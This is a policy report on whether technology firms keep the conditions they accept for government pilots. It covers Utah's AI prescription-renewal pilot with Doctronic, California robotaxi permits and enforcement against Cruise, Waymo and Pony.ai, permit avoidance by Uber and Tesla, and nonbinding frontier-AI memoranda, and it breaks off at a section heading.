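# Do AI developers keep the conditions they accept to win government pilots?

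## How a government pilot comes with conditions

A government pilot is a limited trial of a technology before it has general approval. A public body permits the trial, buys the technology or supplies the data. For example, a state may let driverless taxis carry passengers in one city, or a hospital may give a software firm patient records to build a diagnostic tool. In return, the firm accepts conditions, such as reporting every crash or not selling the records. Pilots have multiplied over the past decade, partly through "regulatory sandboxes", in which a regulator relaxes some rules for selected firms and supervises them while they try out a product. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Allen (2025) traces the idea to Britain's financial regulator, which announced its sandbox in 2015. By 2023 governments had set up roughly 100 sandboxes.

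Governments now make similar deals with the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of these deals are too recent to have much of a record. Deals over driverless taxis and health data have a longer one, which helps to show whether technology firms keep the conditions they accept.

### What each side gets

Utah has published many of the papers from its pilot with Doctronic, a health-technology company. In October 2025 the state agreed that Doctronic could use an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, which normally requires a licensed clinician's authorisation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title, sets out the terms. The state's licensing division promised not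 to take enforcement action over the renewals for 12 months, as long as the company kept to those terms.

Doctronic gained more than legal cover. Fortune (2026) reported that its founders expected that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year, and that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics. Supervised trials also give firms real-world data and credibility, according to the International Bar Association's *AI and regulatory sandboxes*. Allen cites economists at the Bank for International Settlements who found evidence that Britain's sandbox helped young financial firms raise capital, though they could not rule out that investors simply treated admission as a stamp of approval. Utah tried to guard against this by barring Doctronic from mentioning the agreement in its advertising without the state's written consent.

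The public body wants a service and evidence. The Utah Department of Commerce, for example, hopes to ease shortages of care and to collect 12 months of data before the state changes its law permanently. Pilots may not produce useful evidence, however. Allen finds signs that sandboxes help the firms inside them, but almost no research on what the public gains. Allen also argues that a regulator who picks a firm for a trial can become its cheerleader. This is a serious worry because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* explains, the agency that supervises a sandbox usually also enforces the ordinary rules.

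### The life of one condition

The main safety condition in the Doctronic pilot was that, at first, a physician had to check each renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

The company wrote the first version of the conditions in its proposal, which became a schedule of the contract. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants may suggest their own safety benchmarks, but the office and the licensing agency must approve them, and most applicants go through several rounds of revision. When a condition is set by regulation, some of the bargaining happens in public comments. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed one draft rule on driverless vehicles after stakeholders objected that its wording went further than the underlying statute, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

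The contract required a Utah-licensed physician to review every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients. Physicians would review every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, and then check 5–10% each month. Under this kind of staged permission, approval widens as the firm shows it has met set tests. The contract listed measures, such as how often physicians agreed with the AI, but set no pass mark for any of them. Accounts of the 250 threshold also differ. The signed text counts patients, Fortune reported 250 renewals "per medication category", and the office later described the original rule as 250 prescriptions in total. Someone who takes four drugs is one patient with four prescriptions, so the choice of unit affects how soon the advance checks end.

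The office relies largely on the company's own reports to monitor the pilot. Each month Doctronic must send the office its counts of accepted and refused renewals, its rates of agreement with physicians, information about complaints and a random sample of cases. It must also tell users how to complain directly to the state. The law requires the office to audit participants, and the office later added third-party validation of the company's figures, according to slides for the medical board in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

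About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports and found them in "substantial compliance", according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office and Doctronic had also agreed to start with safety figures and leave economic and public-health data for later. An outsider who compared the reports with the signed contract without knowing of that change could easily have mistaken the missing data for a violation.

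On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The board can only advise, and the office has the power to change or cancel the pilot. The board's main complaint, as the officials summarised it, was about the design of the trial, and nobody with authority had found that Doctronic broke a term.

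If the office had found a failure, it could have demanded fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan proved inadequate, the agreement would become void and the licensing division could enforce the ordinary law again. The office may also end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The failure clause has no penalty between extra paperwork and the end of the pilot. Utah has since added one for newer pilots in which an AI system recommends treatment. In those pilots, every decision goes back to human review after a severe adverse event.

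Conditions also change while a pilot runs. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026), officials considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's electronic health record. They recommended encouraging this rather than requiring it or leaving the terms alone. The drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record matters most, and a requirement could shut out many people without a regular doctor, a group that one estimate puts at 22.1% of Utah adults. Officials also wanted Doctronic to drop flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and to delete website terms claiming that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They called such disclaimers inconsistent with the pilot, but they proposed a revision and made no finding of a violation.

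The office and the company later changed the 250 rule. Each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can move to lighter checks, and the office must still approve the move. This is stricter than a single total, which could have let a drug advance after physicians had seen very few renewals of it. Newer pilots require the AI and the physicians to agree in at least 95% of cases, a pass mark that Doctronic's contract lacked.

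On 24 November 2026 the office and a state legislator posted draft language for a law on clinical AI (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. A paragraph from one company's proposal may therefore end up, in some form, binding every company in the state.

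### Who can enforce a condition

The same promise can be nearly unbreakable or have almost no force, depending on its legal form. The table lists the forms from strongest to weakest.

| Legal form | Who can enforce it | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Regulators, prosecutors and sometimes people whom the firm has harmed | Fines, court orders, criminal penalties, damages |
| Permit | The agency that issued it | Restrictions, suspension, revocation, and fines where a statute allows them |
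| Contract or data-sharing agreement | The parties | Termination, damages, deletion of data, any penalty agreed in advance |
| Memorandum | Nobody, if the text disclaims legal force | Either side can stop cooperating |
| Public pledge | Nobody directly | Bad publicity and lost business; sometimes a consumer-protection case if the pledge was deceptive |

Pilots often rest on more than one of these. Doctronic's contract sets no fine, but under the version of the statute in FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-302. Regulatory mitigation agreements*, the office may immediately remove a participant that violates its agreement, and civil and criminal penalties still apply. Utah law also lets the state write civil fines and restitution to users into such agreements, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The European Union gives firms less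 relief. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that other generally applicable laws still apply inside the AI Act's sandboxes, with a narrow exception for some uses of personal data.

A permit gives regulators power over a firm because the firm cannot operate without it. California used this power in 2023, when it suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits. Under rules the state adopted in 2026, officials can also impose partial penalties by limiting a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather in which it drives, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Police officers can issue a notice when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *California's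 New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Many of the commitments that frontier AI developers have made fall at the bottom of the table. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is "voluntary, not legally binding", and its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* carries the same disclaimer. Under the OpenAI memorandum, cooperation on security risks "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, so the company could share nothing through such a programme without violating the memorandum. Memorandums can be more specific. Those that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S.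 Government*. Public pledges, such as those that leading AI companies made at the White House in 2023, lack even a signed agreement.

### Kinds of condition and kinds of outcome

Conditions fall into four kinds. An invented case shows the difference. Suppose a city lets a firm deliver medicines by drone.

- **Reporting:** the firm must tell the city about any crash within 24 hours.
- **Limits on operation:** it may fly only in daylight and only over two named districts.
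- **Limits on data use:** it must delete camera footage after seven days.
- **Promised delivery:** it will serve six outlying villages by the end of the year.

Doctronic's contract contains the first three kinds. The company must file monthly reports, may renew only the drugs on a fixed list, and may not sell user data even in anonymised form. It made no firm promise of delivery. Its proposal described benefits that "could be far-reaching" but did not commit to a number of patients or a reduction in waiting times. Doctronic had therefore not violated any condition when the office reported after three months that it had no robust evidence of benefits.

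This report therefore distinguishes four outcomes: breach, shortfall, avoidance and renegotiation. A breach is conduct that a regulator, court, auditor or the firm itself has found to violate a condition in force. The firm commits a breach, for example, if the city's auditor finds that the drones flew at night. A shortfall is a promised result that did not arrive, whether or not a contract required it, such as when the firm reaches only four of the six villages. It is also a breach if the promise was binding and the city finds a violation. A firm practises avoidance if it splits its flights among several small companies so that each falls under lighter rules. If the city agrees halfway through to let the firm keep footage for 14 days, the two have renegotiated the condition, and the firm can delete the footage on day 12 without violating it.

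An open investigation, a lawsuit, a press report or a letter from a medical board does not count as a breach. This strict standard leaves out violations that nobody discovers or rules on, so the number of breaches on record is a minimum. A looser standard would be worse, because the count would depend as much on how many critics a firm has as on how the firm behaved. Renegotiation can tighten a condition, as Utah did with its 250 rule after experience, but a firm can also use it to weaken one. A simple count of breaches would miss this, so renegotiations need a separate record.

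### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

Robotaxi and health-data firms resemble frontier AI developers in ways that bear on compliance. They know far more about their own systems than officials do, they are under commercial pressure to expand, and they often deal with governments that badly want the technology to succeed. Robotaxi permits are the better guide to permission granted in stages, and health-data agreements to secrecy. Misuse of a patient record, like a safety test that a developer quietly skipped, may leave no trace outside the company, whereas a robotaxi crash happens on a public street.

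The comparison is weakest on leverage. A robotaxi company cannot carry passengers without a permit, and a health-data firm cannot use records that a hospital withholds. Frontier AI developers have usually been able to build and sell a model without asking for anything comparable, so they lose less by rejecting a government's terms. Allen makes the related point that regulators learn nothing from sandboxes about firms that claim the law does not apply to them at all.

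Withdrawing permission also achieves less with AI than with cars. A state can order cars off the road, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Governments may also come to depend on the few companies they are trying to supervise. In its memorandum with OpenAI, the British government seeks the company's help with public services and computing infrastructure, and also seeks to learn more about the security risks of advanced models.

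## Robotaxi permits in California

California has required permits for self-driving cars since 2014. State agencies have published many of the orders, sworn statements and settlement papers from enforcement cases, so outsiders can trace a permit condition from the rule that set it to the penalty for breaking it.

### Two regulators

A robotaxi company needs permission from two state agencies. The DMV decides whether its cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in them and charge fares.

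A company applying to the DMV describes the conditions in which its cars can drive, such as the districts, speeds and weather. The DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company must get further approval before it expands into new areas. The CPUC then examines the company's passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders will find the right car and reach staff during the ride.

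The DMV regulates driving safety and the CPUC regulates passenger service, and each keeps to its own role. For example, in the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff approved a wider service for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and had asked for local control. The staff answered that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility and that they could not reopen the commission's policy on local control, so a city can object to robotaxis but cannot keep them out. The staff did press Waymo on how it stops children from riding alone, which is part of the CPUC's role.

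The DMV's and CPUC's conditions are linked. A company with a driverless passenger service must send every report it owes the DMV to the CPUC at the same time. If the DMV suspends its driverless permit, the company also loses the right to carry passengers without a driver. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) sets out both rules. That ruling opened the commission's case against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

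### From safety driver to paid rides

A company normally climbs through three stages, with a permit from each agency at every stage.

| Stage | DMV permit | CPUC permit | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with a safety driver | Testing permit (since 2014) | Drivered pilot | No |
| Trial with nobody at the wheel | Driverless testing permit (since 2018) | Driverless pilot | No |
| Public service with nobody at the wheel | Deployment permit (since 2018) | Driverless deployment | Yes |

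The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists a fourth passenger permit, "drivered deployment", for paid rides with a safety driver aboard.

California's first permit conditions were modest. A company had to register each car and driver, put the drivers through a defensive-driving course and take out $5 million in insurance (Autoblog, 2014). A one-year permit for 10 vehicles and 20 drivers cost $150.

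The DMV added more rules in 2018, when it first allowed cars with nobody at the wheel. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) summarises these rules. Test drivers needed three years' experience, no more than one penalty point and a clean drink-driving record for ten years. Each year the company had to report its test mileage and every "disengagement", when the system failed or the driver had to take over for safety. A driverless car needed a communication link to a remote operator, and the police needed a plan for dealing with it. Before it could charge passengers, a company had to certify that its cars could obey all the rules of the road.

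These rules required the least of companies with the most advanced permits. State rules did not require a company with a deployment permit to send the DMV crash or disengagement reports, although companies continued to report crashes and federal rules required them to. Testing permits also had to be renewed, but under the California Code of Regulations' *Section 228.14* (2018), a deployment permit lasted until the DMV withdrew it or the company gave it up. The DMV therefore had fewer routine chances to check cars that carried paying passengers than to check prototypes.

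The 2018 rules also set no minimum mileage for a company to move to the next stage. California issued permits in stages, but without some of the fixed tests that distinguish staged permission from a series of separate applications.

### The Cruise crash

The CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service* (2023) approved a larger driverless service for Cruise on 10 August 2023. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit. The DMV instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

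At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and then fled. The impact threw the woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). It had not detected that she was underneath, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

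Cruise contacted several agencies the next day, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, but they did not all receive the same information. The table draws on the DMV's order, the prosecutors' statement and two sworn statements by CPUC analysts (Kong, 2023, *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*; Dilgassa, 2023). The last row is Cruise's account.

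| Agency | What Cruise told or showed it on 3 October | When it had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary and a written report, neither of which mentioned the dragging; that part of the video failed to play in the meeting | 3 October |
| DMV | A video that ended when the car first stopped | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call in which Cruise's representative described only the immediate stop | 19 October |
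| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging | 3 October |

Cruise had given both state agencies an account that seemed complete but left out the dragging. The DMV found out about the dragging from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA. The CPUC learned in a meeting with the DMV on 11 October that the DMV was trying to obtain a longer video. If Cruise had answered to a single regulator, the omission could have gone undetected for much longer.

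On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on two grounds:

- **Safety:** the DMV determined that the cars were not safe for public operation. The attempt to pull over indicated that they might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in a crash.
- **Misrepresentation:** Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the second movement at the meeting on 3 October.

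The DMV also suspended the driverless testing permit but let Cruise continue to test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The suspension had no fixed end, and Cruise could apply to get the permits back. The Assembly's paper and some news reports incorrectly call it a revocation.

Cruise's misrepresentation was clearly a breach, because a regulator found that the company had not been truthful when the rules required it. The safety ground does not by itself show a breach, because a company can follow every rule and still run a car that turns out to be dangerous. A regulator needs the power to stop a dangerous car whether or not the company broke a rule.

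### Cruise's explanation

On the day of the suspension, Cruise published a blog post that described the dragging and said the company had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video". Kong swore that this was inaccurate. The CPUC received the full video more than two weeks after the crash, and only because it had sent Cruise a formal request for data.

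Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. According to their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, more than 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, had heard about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full 45-second video without commentary and wait for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise described what they had missed.

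The lawyers concluded that Cruise's leaders had been "fixated" on correcting news stories that blamed a Cruise car for the first impact. In messages from that night, one executive wrote that the company was "under siege", and staff discussed shorter cuts of the video that would make the human driver's fault clear. The lawyers found that Cruise had probably not shown those cuts to regulators. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no evidence that anyone had set out to mislead officials.

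The report is too critical of Cruise to dismiss as a whitewash, but it is seriously limited because the lawyers interviewed no government officials and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Cruise employees told them that the CPUC had turned down an offer to watch the full video, but Kong swore that Cruise made no such offer during the call on 3 October.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California found that Cruise also omitted the dragging from its written report to NHTSA, which a bad connection cannot explain. NHTSA's form required a description of events after the crash. A second report, ten days after the accident, did not correct the omission. In 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge goes well beyond the lawyers' conclusion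 that nobody had tried to mislead.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October, so it probably wasn't determined to hide the evidence. Most likely, its staff wanted to control the story and told officials as little as they thought they could. This does not excuse the company under the CPUC's rules, which forbid misleading the commission even by an unintended omission. Such a rule is useful for any condition that depends on a firm's own reports, because it is much easier to prove that a firm left out a fact than that it meant to mislead.

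### The penalties and the end of the service

In December 2023 the CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not face a penalty. The CPUC said Cruise had withheld a full account for 15 days, from 3 to 18 October.

Cruise (2024) offered to settle for $75,000 and promised to give the CPUC more crash reports, as well as monthly data on cars that staff had to retrieve from traffic. Nine employees had left the company, along with its chief executive and its chief product officer. Cruise asked to work out the details in the commission's mediation programme, but Judge Robert Mason refused because Cruise was the only party to the case and would be negotiating "against and with itself".

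Mason asked in the CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024) why Cruise should not pay $112,500 instead, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, and the commission approved it in June 2024.

The penalty was the maximum under one section of the law, though Claims Journal (2024) reported that it was the most the CPUC could impose. The commission's December order had also cited a section that allows fines of up to $100,000 per offence and another that treats each day as a separate offence. Under those sections, the maximum fine for 15 days would have been $1.5 million. The settlement left open whether the commission could have used the higher scale against a robotaxi company.

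The federal penalties were larger. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, submit a plan to improve its crash reporting, and meet the regulator every quarter for at least two years (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). The criminal case ended in November with a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement that let prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms within three years. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million.

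Losing the permits did more damage to Cruise. It stopped driverless operations across the country after the DMV's order and never regained permission to run without a driver in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and confirmed in February 2025 that the passenger service would not return. Most of the promised federal oversight therefore covered a business that was already closing.

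### The rules of April 2026

The voluntary fleet cut in August 2023 showed that the DMV could request changes from a company or shut down its service, but had no power to impose lesser restrictions. The rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 fill much of that gap. Under these rules, the DMV can limit a fleet's size, location, speed and hours, the types of road it uses and the weather it drives in. It can also require a company to put a person back in the car.

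A company that wants a limit lifted must submit data on how it has fixed the problem. The power to set limits makes it easier for officials to act early, because they can respond to a fault in one setting without ending a service that works elsewhere. The new limits are an example of graduated sanctions, though they carry no fines.

The DMV previously learned of stalled robotaxis mainly from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. Companies must now report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human to move it, including how long it was there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Companies with deployment permits must also report crashes to the DMV, even if the federal government drops its own requirement. The DMV has replaced disengagement reports with reports of sudden braking by test vehicles, and all companies must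 report system failures and total mileage.

Another new duty addresses a failure in San Francisco in December 2025. During a power cut, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also order robotaxis out of an emergency area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV. Conditions like these are easy to check because phone logs record when calls were answered, whereas a duty to respond "promptly" would have left much more room for argument.

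The notices that police can issue for traffic violations are weaker. A manufacturer must forward each "notice of noncompliance" to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. But the rules specify no penalty, and the police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on companies to forward the notices issued against them. The Assembly's staff could not see how an officer would confirm that a notice had arrived. Requiring the police to send the DMV a copy would solve most of this problem.

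The 2026 rules also require a company to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before it can apply for the next, and to submit a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe. The mileage requirement is low, given that companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. The safety argument may matter more, depending on how closely the DMV examines it.

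The industry gained something from the new rules as well, because they opened the state to driverless trucks, which California had previously banned.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

Waymo soon became a test of the targeted approach. It had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix (Popa 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). In its June recall report to NHTSA, Waymo described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Freeway rides began to return in late July (Holt 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

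The problem recurred after the fix. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. A video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless rides and tests on every freeway in the state. It described the company's freeway operations as "an imminent hazard to public safety". The public first learned of the order on 17 November, when a newspaper reported it.

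The ban is much narrower than Cruise's suspension. Waymo can still use surface streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. It can also test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, which returns it to the first stage for that type of road. The restriction came five days after the second incident, whereas the DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise. Missing footage caused part of the Cruise delay, but it is also easier to restrict one type of road quickly than to suspend a company's whole business.

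Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Those areas include Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority.

On the public record, this was a failed correction, which in this report's terms is a shortfall and not a breach. The DMV found that the cars were dangerous and that the remedy had not worked. Its statement that the incursions recurred "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" is part of the case for calling this a breach. But Waymo had resumed freeway rides by November, and the DMV did not accuse it of ignoring the earlier restriction or hiding what had happened.

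Waymo's permit depends on its certification that its cars can obey the rules of the road, and driving into a closed work zone is hard to reconcile with that. If the DMV or a court found that the certification was wrong, or that a car had broken a traffic law in violation of the permit, the classification would change to a breach.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions and that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents". *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) also reports the company's claim that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse.

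Those figures are relevant to whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, but they are weak evidence about work zones, which make up a small part of all driving and where a single mistake could kill a construction worker. Waymo's recall report also lists more than a dozen incursions, which makes the word "isolated" hard to accept. However, Waymo disclosed those incursions in a federal filing, and that candour distinguishes it from Cruise.

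The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo's cars must be able to detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable. A good test would include staged work zones and police stops that Waymo had not seen in advance, because Waymo's own earlier software fix failed within about three months of the cars' return.

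### How many firms have lost permits

At least 58 companies have held a California permit to test with a safety driver since 2014. The true number is probably higher, because companies have entered and left the program and the DMV's lists show only who holds a permit at a given time. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies held this permit in June 2026, down from a peak of 58. The California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* (2025) listed 30 in March 2025.

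The Assembly's staff wrote that the DMV had taken action against only two manufacturers, Pony.ai and Cruise, but they missed at least one. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021) reported that in early 2021 the DMV suspended the testing permit of an unnamed company that had not filed its annual report.

Pony.ai, which has most of its operations in China, lost two permits in less than a year. In October 2021 one of its driverless cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, and the DMV withdrew its permit to test without a driver. Federal investigators traced the crash to tiny rounding errors, which the software could misread as a sign that the car was in the wrong place. The system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai fixed the code and recalled three vehicles but did not get this permit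 back, according to CleanTechnica's *Pony.ai Loses California AV Testing Permit* (2022).

In May 2022 the DMV also revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers. While reviewing the company's renewal application, the DMV had found numerous violations on the driving records of its 71 safety drivers, according to Automotive Fleet's *Pony.ai Loses Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles with Driver* (2022). The revocation left the company with no active testing permits in California (Wessling, 2022, *California DMV suspends another Pony.ai test permit*). The DMV later reinstated Pony.ai, but only for testing with a safety driver, and the company was back on the DMV's list in March 2025.

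The Fremont crash was a technical failure, but the company also breached the rules by not meeting their standards for drivers' records. The DMV might have missed the breach if the permit had not come up for renewal, which the 2018 rules did not require for deployment permits.

At least three companies have had a permit suspended or revoked, or about one in 20 of the 58 that held permits at the peak. That share may understate the industry's misconduct, because many permit-holders do little or no driving and so have few conditions to break. Of the 63 annual reports that companies filed for 2020, 33 came from permit-holders that had not tested on California's public roads.

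The record is very different for the highest level of permit, which lets companies deploy cars with no human driver. Only Cruise, Nuro and Waymo have received one. The DMV has suspended one of the three and barred another from freeways. Three companies are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the answer depends heavily on whether one counts permits or cars in regular use. Neither count includes the driving that companies such as Uber and Tesla have done outside the stricter permits.

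## Operating outside the stricter permit

A company can keep every condition it accepts by avoiding permits with demanding ones. This is often legal and leaves regulators no broken conditions to record. Uber avoided California's testing permit by moving its cars to another state. Tesla has stayed in California and offers rides that state law does not classify as autonomous.

### Uber in San Francisco and Arizona

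On 14 December 2016 Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee at the wheel who could take over. Uber had no DMV permit to test such cars, though twenty other companies did. It argued that it did not need one because California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring, and Uber's cars still needed someone to monitor them.

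The DMV rejected this argument the same day and threatened legal action. Any company testing with a safety driver could have made the same claim, so almost no one would have needed a testing permit under Uber's reading. Uber kept its cars on the road for another week. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 of them and offered to help the company apply for a permit.

The permit was cheap, but it would have required Uber to report its crashes to the DMV, and applying would have meant giving up its legal argument.

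The next day Uber sent the cars by truck to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them. Ducey had ordered state agencies in 2015 to support the testing of self-driving cars. Arizona required no special permit for testing with a person at the wheel, and no regular reports on how often that person took over. Uber got a California permit in March 2017 but kept much of its testing in Arizona.

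On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

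The board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber stopped testing in every city after the crash. Eight days later Ducey suspended its testing in Arizona, calling the crash "an unquestionable failure to comply" with his expectation that companies put public safety first. This was an expectation rather than a condition, and Arizona had set few specific requirements that Uber could have broken before the fatal crash, so the state had little reason to step in earlier.

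Herzberg might still have died under California's permit, because it also allowed testing with a single safety driver, who could have been just as distracted. But officials would have had more information and a permit they could withdraw.

### Tesla's charter permit

Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area relies on much the same legal definition that Uber cited in 2016. In March 2025 the CPUC gave Tesla a charter-party carrier permit, at first to carry its own employees, according to TTNews' *Tesla Approved to Offer Passenger Rides in California*. Limousine companies hold the same permit. In July Tesla told the commission it would extend the service to employees' friends and families and to selected members of the public.

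The CPUC allowed Tesla to carry the public only in ordinary cars with human drivers. *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch* (Fuentes, Pena and Behle, 2025) includes the commission's statement that Tesla could not carry the public in an autonomous vehicle, even with a safety driver. That week Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said the company was "getting the regulatory permission to launch" in the Bay Area. The CPUC said Tesla had not applied for permission to run an autonomous service.

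The distinction depends on a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3 the system can drive by itself in certain conditions. Tesla classes the software in its Bay Area cars, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as Level 2.

Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, confirmed on a podcast in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service". Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’* also quotes Tsen's view that the person at the wheel is the driver, "not a safety driver". Tsen believed that Tesla had no DMV permit either, but the DMV had said in 2025 that Tesla had held a permit to test with a safety driver since 2014.

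Tesla therefore does not have to send the CPUC the trip data that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, must provide. The data include where each trip went, how far the car drove and how long it sat idle. Those two companies must also report each time a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote help. The commission publishes these figures every quarter. The DMV's reporting rules for autonomous vehicles do not cover Tesla's charter rides either.

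The charter permit also lets Tesla charge fares, because its cars are legally ordinary cars with drivers. Companies still testing autonomous cars cannot charge fares.

Charter vehicles still need a 19-point inspection before they enter service and at regular intervals afterwards, and Tesla must still report certain crashes to NHTSA. Tesla (2025) wrote in comments to the CPUC that it had completed more than 40,000 rides in California since July. It had reported three incidents to NHTSA and blamed none on the software. In one, a passenger opened a door into the path of a cyclist, and in the other two, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind.

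### Tesla's case for the lighter rules

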